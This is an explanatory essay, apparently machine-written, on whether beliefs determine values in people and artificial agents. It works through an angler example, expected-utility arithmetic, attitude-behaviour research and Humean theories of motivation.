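# Whether beliefs determine values in artificial agents

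## What the claim says and the three things "determine" can mean

Psychologists and philosophers often describe human conduct as a chain in which beliefs about the world shape values, values shape attitudes to particular things, and attitudes shape actions. For example, someone who believes that strangers are mostly selfish may come to value self-reliance, dislike a neighbourhood lending scheme and decline to join it. Researchers who build and study artificial agents have begun to describe machines in the same way, which raises the question of whether a machine with the right beliefs would end up with the right values.

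No single text is the source of the whole chain. Its later links come from social psychology. In 1988 Homer and Kahle proposed that values form attitudes and that attitudes lead to behaviour, a scheme that *Consumer Values, Attitudes, and Behavior towards Plant-Based Alternatives* applies to food. Behaviour also affects values. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) points out that people drift towards situations that suit their values, and that what they do there strengthens those values. The step from beliefs to values is the contested one, and much of the trouble with it comes from imprecise wording.

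### Belief, ontology, value, attitude

A belief is a state that represents how things are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science identifies it by its role: evidence typically produces it, people treat it as settled when they reason, and it disposes them to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. A belief need not involve strong conviction. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts thinking that a coffee mug is on the desk as a belief.

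Whether machines have beliefs depends on the theory of belief. Older writers attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only if they took a belief to be little more than a pattern of behaviour. Large language models have made it harder to defend limiting machine belief to such theories. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) avoids the dispute by using "belief" in a functional sense, in which a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps explain and predict what it does.

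An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and relations it uses to describe the world, such as rivers, trout, owners and pains. The agent forms its beliefs in these terms, and two agents can share an ontology while disagreeing about nearly everything. A worldview is the set of a person's or model's most general beliefs about reality, human nature, knowledge and what matters.

"Value" is harder to define. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) compare ten definitions from the research literature. They find wide agreement that values guide behaviour by marking some outcomes or actions as desirable, but very little on what sort of thing a value is. Kluckhohn called it a conception, while Braithwaite and Blamey spoke of principles. Rokeach, Schwartz and Feather all called it a belief, which Rokeach described as an enduring belief that one way of acting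 or living is preferable to its opposite. On that definition, the claim that beliefs determine values is trivially true, because a change of value is a change of belief. The claim is substantive only if values could in principle stay the same while beliefs change. Values in this sense are usually taken to be what an agent cares about.

Social psychologists define an attitude as a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing or act, such as liking oat milk or disapproving of angling. Attitudes link values to conduct. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes a study in which participants read about hypothetical situations, each with two possible actions that expressed different values. The participants' values correlated with their choices, but had no further effect once the researchers controlled for how attractive each option seemed.

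Philosophers use "attitude" much more broadly. A propositional attitude is any relation between a thinker and a proposition (roughly, what a sentence expresses), such as believing, hoping or fearing that it will rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides these into belief-like and desire-like attitudes, commonly distinguished by whether the state has to fit the world or the world has to fit the state. Beliefs and desires are both attitudes in this sense. Social psychologists also often write "attitude" where others would write "belief". The chain concerns attitudes in the narrower sense of evaluations.

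### Values that depend on beliefs, and values that may not

People value some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. English uses "want" for both, so *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates them with a small piece of decision theory. A woman has pneumonia, and her sibling must decide whether to give her penicillin. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that expresses how much the sibling prefers it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies. A separate function holds the sibling's beliefs, as the probability of each outcome given each action. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action adds up the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

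$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o\mid a)$$

Penicillin comes out at 0.9 and doing nothing at 0.3, so the sibling gives the penicillin.

Now suppose the sibling becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. The sibling now dreads the drug instead of prizing it, but the utility function has not changed. The drug had only instrumental value, meaning that the sibling valued it because of what they believed it would lead to. The sister's survival had terminal value, meaning that the sibling valued it for its own sake. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that utility in this sense does not measure pleasure or self-interest. The theory therefore fits an agent who gives up some good of her own to spare other people pain just as well as it fits a selfish one.

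In the formalism, beliefs completely determine instrumental values once the utility function is fixed, so that half of the claim is trivial. The other half, that beliefs determine terminal values, is impossible because the formalism gives beliefs no way to change the utility function. This is a modelling choice, so it doesn't prove anything about people or machines. According to the essay, human brains probably don't keep the two kinds of value properly separate.

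### The angler

An angler fishes every weekend and thinks that fish feel nothing. He then reads research that convinces him they feel pain, and he stops fishing. Real anglers face a similar situation. Muir, Keown and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Attitudes towards catch-and-release recreational angling, angling practices and perceptions of pain* that some debate remained but that recent research seemed to support the idea that fish can suffer.

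His belief, his attitude to angling and his behaviour all changed, but that doesn't settle whether a terminal value did. Suppose a day's fishing is worth 1 to him, before counting any suffering, and a day at home is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability he gives to fish feeling pain, and *w* the weight he gives to the suffering a day's fishing would cause if they do. Fishing then has an expected utility of 1 − *wp*, and he goes whenever that is above zero.

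Perhaps he minded suffering all along, with *w* at 5. Reading the research then raised *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, which lowered fishing's score from 0.95 to −3.5 without changing his values. Or perhaps he had never cared what any animal felt, so *w* was 0 and fishing scored 1. Something in his reading then moved him, and *w* rose to 5 as *p* rose to 0.9. Fishing again ended up at −3.5. An observer would see him give up fishing in either case.

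How the angler treats dogs helps tell the histories apart, because he never doubted that dogs feel pain. If suffering always mattered to him, he was already careful with dogs, and the news about fish won't change how he treats them. If his concern is new, he should start treating dogs better too, although he has learned nothing about them. His response would also be informative if the research turned out to be wrong. An angler who stopped fishing only because he believed fish feel pain would have no reason left not to fish. If he still couldn't bring himself to hook a fish, he would have acquired a value that no longer depends on the belief that started it, or perhaps just a squeamishness.

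### Three readings of "determine"

On the causal reading, "beliefs determine values" means that changing an agent's beliefs changes its values, whether or not the change makes sense. If the research gave the angler nightmares, and the nightmares made him care about animals, the claim would be true of him on this reading. The natural test is an experiment in which a researcher changes one belief in a random half of a group of people, or in one of two copies of a machine, and then measures values on matters that the new belief does not concern, such as the dogs. Correlations are much weaker evidence because values may be causing beliefs. For example, a man who loves fishing has a motive to doubt that fish feel pain.

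The rational reading concerns what a belief commits a rational agent to, whether or not the agent follows through. Imagine that the angler has a brother who reads the same research, accepts every word of it and goes on fishing without a qualm. Has he made a mistake? Someone who holds the rational reading about terminal values, and thinks that fish pain is a case of it, has to answer yes. Expected utility theory finds no fault with him, since a *w* of 0 is as permissible as any other. (About instrumental values the rational reading is close to a truism. A person who hates causing pain and believes that hooks cause it is committed, other things being equal, to disliking hooks.)

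Surveys cannot settle whether the claim is true in this sense, because the brothers who stayed unmoved might all be irrational and those who were converted might have given in to sentiment. Relevant evidence would be an argument that nobody can fully grasp what pain is without having some reason to care about it, or a convincing description of an agent who fully grasps it, reasons without error and does not care.

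On the constitutive reading, values take their content from the agent's ontology and have none without it. The angler cannot think suffering bad unless he has some notion of suffering and of what can suffer. Suppose he had learned that what he called pain in fish is really two processes, one that registers damage and one that resembles fear, and that neither is quite what he had meant. His value would no longer refer to anything definite, and the arithmetic would not help him, because *p* would no longer be the probability of anything definite. Such a change in an agent's concepts is called an ontology shift. To assess the constitutive reading, researchers have to examine how an agent represents what it values and whether those representations still refer to anything after its concepts change. Even if the reading is correct, "determine" is too strong a word for it, because the angler and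 his brother may share every concept they have and still disagree about whether a trout's pain matters.

### Two versions for artificial agents

In a machine, the world model corresponds to the angler's *p*. It predicts what will happen given what the agent has observed and what it does. Some designs also have a separate, explicit utility function. Others have none, and their developers train them with reward, a number that scores behaviour. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but this does not settle whether the trained agent cares about the reward, about whatever the developers meant the reward to track, or about nothing at all.

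Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing, which sets its weights, the numbers that control how it responds. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues report that for Meta's Llama 3.1 this meant fine-tuning on example answers, keeping those of the model's own answers that were rated highly by a second model trained on human preferences, and adjusting the weights directly towards answers that people preferred. On one account they cite, pre-training teaches a model a range of characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, can also change the persona, but without changing the weights.

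One recent statement of the chain is in Lin's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, which is about differences in how people and programs play video games. Lin holds that the explanation of a decision has to stop at belief. An agent acts on premises it accepts without further justification, much as arithmetic rests on unproved axioms, and these premises need not be rational or even correct. Beliefs inform values, values shape what the agent does, and the agent revises its beliefs when it perceives the results. Lin also reverses the familiar order of explanation, in which solving a problem seems to create value. On Lin's view, belief comes first, value arises when something validates the belief, and agents construct problems to test what they already believe.

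Lin's example is money, which has value only while people trust the authority that issues it. Zimbabwe's currency lost its value during hyperinflation as people lost that trust. This example provides limited support because the value lost was instrumental, and Zimbabweans presumably cared about food and rent as much as before. It is closer to the constitutive reading, since a banknote counts as money only because people believe in it.

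A bigger difficulty is that Lin's dissertation defines belief very broadly, as something an agent accepts as "true or useful", and elsewhere lists needs, desires and goals as the irreducible sources of action. A premise that an agent accepts because it is useful, and that is enough by itself to make the agent act, plays the role that most philosophers assign to desire. Under so broad a definition, belief comes first almost by definition. Lin supports the scheme mainly by analogy and offers it as a proposal, so it is more useful as a clear statement of the chain than as evidence for it.

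Lopez-Sola and colleagues claim that a model's worldview lies beneath its persona. They take this ordering from the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera, who proposed that a person's impulses pass through their worldview before persona and culture shape them. Their example is two models with the same Assistant persona, equally helpful and harmless, one of which takes human nature to be good and the other selfish. If a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first model may encourage forgiveness and the second may advise caution.

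As with the angler, both models may have the same goal, the user's good, and disagree only about how likely the offender is to do it again. The word "worldview" is also a problem because it can include values. Koltko-Rivera's scheme covers value alongside reality, human nature and knowledge, and the questionnaire that Lopez-Sola and colleagues built on it includes items on the purpose of life and the source of morality. We should expect a worldview defined this way to predict values, since it already contains them. The suggestion that pre-training fixes worldviews more than post-training does is conditional, and it fits poorly with their own finding that one post-trained model described a bleaker world than the pre-trained model it came from.

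### What depends on the answer

If beliefs determined terminal values, either by causing them or by giving reasons for them, developers could do much to give a machine good values by making its beliefs accurate, provided that accurate beliefs led to good values. If beliefs do not determine terminal values, a machine could know everything about pain in fish and still not care, like the angler's brother. The orthogonality thesis makes the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

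Many developers hope to use value learning instead of writing values down. In value learning, a machine infers what people value from their behaviour, words or judgements. A household assistant that saw the angler quit and concluded that he no longer liked fishing might order live lobsters for his dinner. One that concluded that he minds animals suffering would have a reason to check first. Lin notes that, in general, a single piece of behaviour can fit many different preference orderings.

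The problem also arises, in another form, when the values are written down. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app for a mutual-aid community in which fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. Then a community that looks after older people wants to use the app. Its older members ask for help with daily tasks and seldom volunteer, so the rule would count them as unfair, and fairness has to be redefined as an even split of the work among the volunteers. This could be a new value, or the old one applied to new facts. The designers need to know which, because a third community will want the app and its circumstances will be different again.

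## How far the chain holds in humans

Psychologists have spent decades testing how beliefs about an act produce an attitude towards it, and how far that attitude leads people to act. They have done much less work on whether beliefs shape what people value.

### From beliefs to an attitude

In the 1960s Martin Fishbein proposed that a person's attitude to an act depends on what they expect it to lead to, and on how good or bad they consider each of those consequences. Psychologists call this an expectancy-value model:

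$$A=\sum_i b_i e_i$$

Here $b_i$ is how strongly the person believes that the act will have consequence *i*, and $e_i$ is how favourably they evaluate that consequence. Researchers measure both with questionnaires. They don't assume that people calculate the sum in their heads.

Suppose the angler thinks it 90% likely that a day's fishing will relax him, which he rates at +2, and 50% likely that he will bring home dinner, which he rates at +1. He thinks it 10% likely that the fish will suffer, which he rates at −3. His attitude comes to 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or 2.0. When the research on fish pain convinces him that suffering is 90% likely, his attitude falls to −0.4.

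None of his three ratings has changed. His brother, who rates the suffering of fish at 0, scores 2.3 before and after reading the same research. In this model, as in expected utility, a new belief can change an attitude only through evaluations the person already has.

Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between beliefs weighted in this way and people's directly reported attitudes. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about a quarter. The link is respectable, but someone who already loves fishing may report whatever beliefs make it look good.

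### From an attitude to an intention

An attitude is only one influence on what a person decides to do. Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's theory of reasoned action adds a subjective norm, which is the pressure a person perceives from people who matter to them. It depends on what the person thinks each of them wants, multiplied by how much the person cares about complying. Attitude and norm together produce an intention:

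$$I=w_1A+w_2N$$

Researchers estimate the weights from data, because some acts depend more on attitude and others more on social pressure. If the angler's friends expect him at the lake, his norm might be +1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, his intention to go fishing falls from 1.6 to 0.16 after he reads the research, so he still slightly intends to go even though he now dislikes the idea.

Ajzen later added perceived behavioural control, meaning how easy or hard the person thinks the act would be, and called the result the theory of planned behaviour. The angler may want to stay at home but find it hard to let his friends down when he is the one with the car. *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* describes a version in which attitudes, norms and perceived control all affect behaviour through intentions.

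### From intentions to behaviour

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept Chinese guests. *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) reports that more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no. The study is a poor test of whether a person's attitude predicts their behaviour, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. It is also easier to refuse a hypothetical guest than one who is present.

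Better-designed studies gave little more support for a link between attitudes and behaviour. *Attitudes versus Actions* (Wicker, 1969) reviewed several dozen of them and found that the two rarely correlated above 0.30 and often hardly correlated at all.

Part of the problem was that researchers had asked about general attitudes and then looked at specific acts. In *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation* (1979), Davidson and Jaccard asked women several questions about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. Pill use correlated at only 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general, but at 0.32 with attitudes to the pill, 0.53 with attitudes to using it, and 0.57 with attitudes to using it within the next two years. Values are more general than any of these attitudes, which suggests that they would predict particular acts poorly.

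Across Armitage and Conner's 185 studies, the theory of planned behaviour accounted for 39% of the variation in intentions and 27% of the variation in behaviour. The second figure slightly overstates how well the theory predicts behaviour, because it includes studies that relied on self-reports. The theory accounted for 31% of the variation where people reported their own behaviour and 21% where researchers observed it or had an objective record.

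*Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, a newer review, covers 86 tests of a revised theory that splits each of its main predictors in two. It divides attitudes into how people expect an act to feel and how useful or harmful they think it is. Expected feelings had a large correlation with intentions, while judgements of usefulness had a medium-to-large one. The more belief-like half of an attitude was the weaker predictor, which suggests that expectancy-value calculations leave out some of what makes people like or dislike things.

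Correlations cannot show that changing someone's attitude or intention would change what they do, so experiments matter more here. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, the treated groups' intentions were 0.66 standard deviations higher than the control groups', but their behaviour differed by only 0.36. In *The Impact of Changing Attitudes, Norms, and Self-Efficacy on Health-Related Intentions and Behavior* (2016), Sheeran, Maki and colleagues did the same for experiments that had changed attitudes. Intentions changed by 0.48 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.38. The change in attitude may not account for all of that 0.38, since a leaflet that improves someone's attitude to exercise may also tell them where the nearest pool is. Even so, this is good evidence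 that attitudes affect behaviour.

The gap between what people favour and what they do, often called the value-action gap, can differ between types of behaviour within one study. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* evaluated P.A.R.T.Y., an injury-prevention programme. Participation and changes in attitude, norms and confidence together explained 23% of the variation in how much young people's intentions to follow traffic rules changed. Stronger intentions led to more of the behaviour the researchers classed as approved, but had no effect on disapproved behaviour. The planned-behaviour model as a whole fitted the data badly.

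### Whether values come before beliefs

None of this research explains where the angler's −3 for suffering came from. That is a question about values, which psychologists usually measure by asking people what matters to them.

Milton Rokeach had people rank two lists of 18 values each. One list contained end states such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, which he called terminal values. The other contained ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious, which he called instrumental values. These labels do not separate what people value for its own sake from what they value for its effects, since a person can care about honesty for its own sake or want freedom only for what it lets them do.

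Shalom Schwartz later proposed ten basic values arranged in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and conflicting ones such as power and universalism on opposite sides. Osman and d'Inverno quote a definition of his that requires a value to apply across situations and to have a rank among the person's other values, and an attitude to trout fishing meets neither requirement.

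Homer and Kahle's 1988 survey of food shoppers is the source of the later links of the chain. People who gave more weight to values such as self-fulfilment tended to think better of natural food, and those who thought better of it tended to buy more of it. The answers fitted a model in which values affected shopping only through attitudes.

Other models would fit the same survey answers. If values shape attitudes and attitudes shape behaviour, then values and behaviour should be unrelated among people with the same attitude. The same pattern would appear if shopping habits shape attitudes and attitudes shape values, or if attitudes shape both of the others. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these models. Homer and Kahle's preferred order therefore rests on the argument that values are broader and more stable than attitudes, which is plausible, but their data didn't show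 it.

Value-belief-norm theory reverses the first link of the chain. Stern, Dietz and colleagues (1999) proposed it in *A Value-Belief-Norm Theory of Support for Social Movements* to explain why people support environmentalism. In their theory, how much a person values nature, other people and themselves affects whether they hold a general belief that human activity easily upsets nature. This belief makes them more aware of threats to what they value, and then more inclined to think they could do something about those threats. The result is a sense of obligation, which the theory calls a personal norm, and this obligation leads them to act.

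An angler who fits this theory would have cared about animals first. His concern would have made him readier to believe the research on fish pain, and from that belief he would have learned what his concern required. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from surveys, so it doesn't establish this order any better than Homer and Kahle's data established theirs. It does show that psychologists who study values disagree about whether values or beliefs come first.

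Rokeach ran one of the few experiments that bear directly on whether new beliefs can change values. In *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971), he described showing students that their peers ranked freedom far above equality. He told them this meant students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited them to compare their own rankings. Control groups got no such information. The students who got it ranked equality higher afterwards, and the change lasted more than a year. They were also more likely than the control students to respond when a civil rights organisation wrote to ask for their support.

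The students had learned something about themselves and their peers, and a value changed, so on the causal reading this supports the claim that beliefs determine values. Rokeach's explanation was that the information made some students dissatisfied with themselves. But it would have done so only if they already minded being selfish, in which case an existing value would explain much of the change. A ranking also cannot show whether students came to care about equality for its own sake or because they wanted to be fair-minded.

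A different kind of experiment suggests that many values have few supporting beliefs. In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Maio and Olson asked people to give their reasons for values such as equality and helpfulness. Just trying to give reasons changed how important people rated the values, apparently because they had seldom thought about why they held them. If a value rested firmly on beliefs, recalling those beliefs should not change it.

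### Beliefs about the world as a whole

The chain's first link is supposed to consist of very general beliefs about what sort of place the world is. Mark Koltko-Rivera's theory of worldviews, from which Lopez-Sola and colleagues derived their questionnaire for language models, is an ambitious account of how such beliefs work in people. According to Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of "The Psychology of Worldviews"*, he holds that when a person acts, an impulse becomes a motivation, which passes through the person's worldview, sense of agency, social and cognitive processes, and culture before it becomes behaviour. When they perceive something, a sensation passes through culture and worldview before it becomes a percept or a concept. The person's behaviour brings new experience, which alters their worldview.

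In Koltko-Rivera's model, motivation comes before worldview, and a worldview can redirect or block what a person already wants but doesn't create the want. Koltko-Rivera built the model from a large review of earlier writing, which cannot show that the stages come in this order.

Research on primal world beliefs, or primals, mostly avoids the problem that Koltko-Rivera's worldviews already include values. In *Primal World Beliefs* (2018), Clifton, Baker and colleagues defined primals as beliefs about the overall character of the world, such as that it is beautiful or dangerous. To find out which of these beliefs people hold and disagree about, they searched for descriptions of the world in 385 sacred texts, novels, speeches, films and other works (*Predictors of young adults primal world beliefs in eight countries*, 2025). They also collected more than 80,000 tweets beginning "The world is".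 From this material they built a 99-item questionnaire that measures 26 primals. Most of these contribute to three broader beliefs: that the world is safe, enticing (interesting and beautiful) and alive (full of intention and purpose). These three fall under an overall belief that the world is good.

People's scores were about as stable as scores for personality traits, with correlations of 0.88 over two weeks and 0.77 over 19 months. They also correlated with many other measures. Seeing the world as safe correlated with optimism at 0.61, and seeing it as enticing correlated with depression at −0.52. Clifton and colleagues suggest that traits such as curiosity or anxiety may partly be sensible responses to the world as a person sees it. An anxious man and his relaxed neighbour might have similar temperaments but different beliefs about how dangerous the world is. The team deliberately left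 the question of causation for later.

In *Theorizing "Primal World Beliefs"* (2024), Mascolo doubts that the primals questionnaire measures well-defined beliefs. He argues that the approach relies on everyday notions of "world" and "belief" that psychologists have not properly worked out, and that primals are partly a product of the method used to find them. Some of the correlations do look partly built in, because we would not expect a severely depressed person to agree that the world is full of beautiful and interesting things.

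Most of these studies compare primals with traits and well-being, which are not values. Comparing the belief that the world is hierarchical with social dominance orientation, a preference for societies in which some groups rank above others, comes closer to the chain's first link. *World Beliefs Predict Self-Reported Sustainable Behaviors Beyond Big Five Personality Traits* (Hämpke, Kerry and Clifton, 2025) cites two earlier studies that found correlations of 0.29 and 0.42 between them. Even the higher figure leaves more than 80% of the variation in the preference unexplained. It may also overstate the influence of belief, because people who see the world as hierarchical think that some people, countries and species are inherently *better* than others, which is already close to a value judgement.

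The same paper reports three studies of its own, with 1,534 Americans in all. In the first, students who saw the world as more hierarchical reported less ethical shopping (a correlation of −0.24) and were less likely to eat a plant-based diet (−0.18). In the third, 248 people answered the same questions about the world twice, three weeks apart. Those who had come to see it as more cooperative or less harmful had slightly stronger intentions to protect the environment, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier behaviour. However, a good week could have improved both their view of the world and their intentions.

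*Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?* (Snook, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports seven studies of 2,245 activists, some of whom had already endorsed or committed violence for their cause. Those who saw the world as less meaningful reported stronger intentions to engage in violent extremism. This is a correlation, and losing faith in one's society could plausibly produce both the sense of meaninglessness and the violent intentions.

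### Attempts to change world beliefs

Life experience seems to have surprisingly little effect on people's world beliefs, so researchers can't rely on it to study how values change when those beliefs do. The University of Pennsylvania describes a survey of 14,481 people that tested 12 hypotheses about how circumstances such as wealth and neighbourhood safety relate to world beliefs. All 12 relationships were weaker than the typical psychologist had predicted. Studies of serious illness and trauma have also found small effects or none.

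Researchers have therefore tried to change people's world beliefs. In *Believing in an Enticing World*, Hämpke, Diller and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 247 school and university students to one of two sets of short daily exercises over nine days. One group thought about good things in their lives, such as a favourite place, and then about what these implied about the world. For example, they imagined how many beautiful places eight billion people could name. The control group described neutral things such as their daily schedule.

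On a scale from 0 to 5, belief that the world is enticing rose by 0.22 in the first group and by 0.08 in the control group. Curiosity and love of learning, the two outcomes most like values, did not rise in either group. Well-being and life satisfaction rose only in the control group, perhaps because its exercises were easier. Two weeks later, the difference in belief had disappeared.

One result seems to favour the causal claim. Students whose belief increased more also tended to become more curious, more optimistic and fonder of learning, and the exercises had a small positive statistical effect on these outcomes through the belief. But the experiment randomised the exercises, not how much each student's belief changed. Some students may have changed in both respects simply because they enjoyed the exercises. The small rise in belief could even reflect students giving the answers they thought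 the researchers wanted after nine days of writing about how wonderful the world is.

A second experiment failed earlier in the chain. In the last of the three sustainability studies, 586 people played an online ball game with two other players, who were in fact part of the program and left some participants out. Those participants felt excluded but still believed the world was as cooperative as before, and their environmental intentions didn't change either. Because the game did not change the belief, the experiment could not test the effect of changing it.

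These results are weak evidence against the causal reading. The nine-day study needed about 250 people to detect a large effect reliably, so it could easily have missed a small one. A shift of a seventh of a point for less than two weeks is also too small and brief to count as a change of worldview. A religious conversion or loss of faith would be a better test, but researchers can't assign either at random.

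### Influence in the other direction

Behaviour can change attitudes as well as follow from them. In the best-known demonstration, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among students paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 in a control group who had told no lie.

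Festinger's explanation was that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when they notice that what they have done conflicts with what they think. The students paid one dollar, unlike those paid twenty, did not have a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so they reduced the discomfort by deciding that turning pegs had been quite interesting.

Daryl Bem offered a simpler explanation. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by watching what they do. Someone who praises a task for only a dollar presumably liked it. When Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part, they guessed that the poorly paid student had enjoyed the tasks more.

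Each of Festinger and Carlsmith's groups had only 20 students, and a much larger test has cast doubt on dissonance as the explanation. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. People who argued against their own view moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference. Dissonance theory predicts that it should, because people who had no choice have an excuse for what they wrote. So acting against an attitude does seem to change it, though perhaps not because of dissonance.

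What people want also affects what they believe. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked participants to write about how meat is produced. Those who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed fewer mental capacities to the animals it came from than those who expected to eat fruit.

Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that this tendency has limits. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can make a case for it that seems reasonable to them, so they can still come to believe something unwelcome if the evidence is strong enough, as the angler did.

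Motivated reasoning also complicates the research on world beliefs. People who think the world is just tend to work harder and be more successful, possibly because they expect hard work to be rewarded. *Testing If Primal World Beliefs Reflect Experiences* points out that successful people also have a motive to believe that the world gives people what they deserve. The same correlation would appear if success led to the belief.

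### What "as they do in humans" can claim

The phrase is most accurate for attitudes. Changing what people expect from an act often changes how they feel about it, and changing their attitude changes their behaviour to some extent. But even these links are loose. Armitage and Conner's review reports correlations of about 0.5 between beliefs and attitudes, 0.49 between attitudes and intentions, and 0.47 between intentions and behaviour. If each step affected only the next, the correlation between beliefs and behaviour would be the product of these three, about 0.12. Beliefs also affect behaviour by other routes, such as norms and perceived control, and imprecise questionnaires make every link look weaker than it is. Even so, we can't predict a person's behaviour from their beliefs with much confidence.

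The claim that beliefs determine values is too strong for terminal values. Rokeach's students are the best evidence for it, but they may have been applying a value they already had. The usual questionnaires cannot settle this, because someone can score high on equality without wanting it for its own sake. A convincing test would need to include something like how the angler treats dogs. Until psychologists have run more tests of that kind, it is safer to assume that an angler who stops fishing after reading about fish pain already minded suffering.

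## Whether a belief can produce a desire

The angler's brother accepted all the research on fish pain and went on fishing. On the rational reading, the question is whether that was a mistake. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no belief on its own commits anyone to wanting anything. His view is still the usual starting point in the philosophy of mind, and some of the arguments about it are now precise enough to check with arithmetic.

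### Hume's claim

Hume held that beliefs represent the world, whereas a desire has no "representative quality" (quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). He also denied that separate things are necessarily connected. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, read him as applying this even to perfectly rational minds, so that no belief rationally requires a desire, or vice versa.

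According to the modern Humean theory of motivation, every action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Holton (2009) notes in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that this goes further than Hume's original thought, which was that beliefs alone are not enough to move anyone.

Humeans accept that a belief can immediately produce a desire. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law (2007) gives the example of someone who learns that the building is on fire and at once wants to get out. On the Humean view, the belief produces this desire only because the person already wants something else, such as to stay alive. Someone without that earlier desire could believe the building is on fire and not want to leave.

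In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong version of the theory, in which reasoning can produce a new desire only if one of its premises is a desire. An angler who already minded suffering fits this version. An angler who had never cared about any animal, and who came to care by reasoning from facts about the nerves of trout, would be a counterexample.

### The argument from direction of fit

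Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has bought the wrong things, but if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. A belief is like the record because it has to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the world has to fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

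Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used this difference to defend Hume. Law sets out the argument like this:

1. Beliefs, and cognitive states in general, have to fit the world.
2. Motivating states are states that the world has to fit.
3. No single state can have both directions of fit.
4. So no belief is a motivating state.

Smith explained the metaphor by how beliefs and desires respond to perception. When a person perceives that something is not so, the belief that it is so tends to disappear, while the desire for it to be so tends to persist and disposes the person to make it so. When the angler looks inside his cool box and sees that it is empty, he stops believing that it is full but still wants it to be, so he casts again.

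Some beliefs don't behave as the first premise requires. Sobel and Copp point out that an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to conclude that the road is wet. A Humean could answer that the tendency exists but something is blocking it, just as sugar is soluble but won't dissolve in water that already holds all the sugar it can. Law replies that with familiar illusions, we have no reason to think the tendency exists.

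Smith's account of belief could be changed to count only perceptions that the driver trusts, but it would then rely on the notion of belief, because to trust a perception that the road is wet is to believe that the road is wet. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief by its direction of fit. It is less serious for the premise, since someone who already knows what a belief is can still accept that beliefs respond to evidence.

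The second premise has a similar problem with desires. Sobel and Copp describe a fair-weather fan who wants the 49ers to win until they start losing. Hopes and intentions are also states that the world has to fit, but they are not obviously desires. Smith responded by widening the theory to cover every "pro-attitude", which includes hopes and wishes. Holton warns that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, the Humean theory becomes true by definition.

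The argument therefore needs a single sense of "direction of fit" that works in every premise. A sense broad enough to cover whatever gets people to act may also cover some beliefs, while one narrow enough to exclude all beliefs may not cover everything that motivates people.

Most critics concentrate on the third premise. Smith thought a state with both directions of fit would be incoherent, because the same perception would tend both to destroy it and to leave it in place. Holton answers with the example of the belief that racism is wrong. Someone who believes this wants there to be less racism, rather than wanting to make racism wrong. The belief has to fit the moral facts, and the world has to fit the desire. Since the belief and the desire have different contents, the contradiction disappears.

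Law argues that both directions of fit can apply even to a single content, if "has to fit" means "ought to fit". Suppose someone offers you a lot of money to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because of the money. These are different kinds of "ought", so one state can be subject to both.

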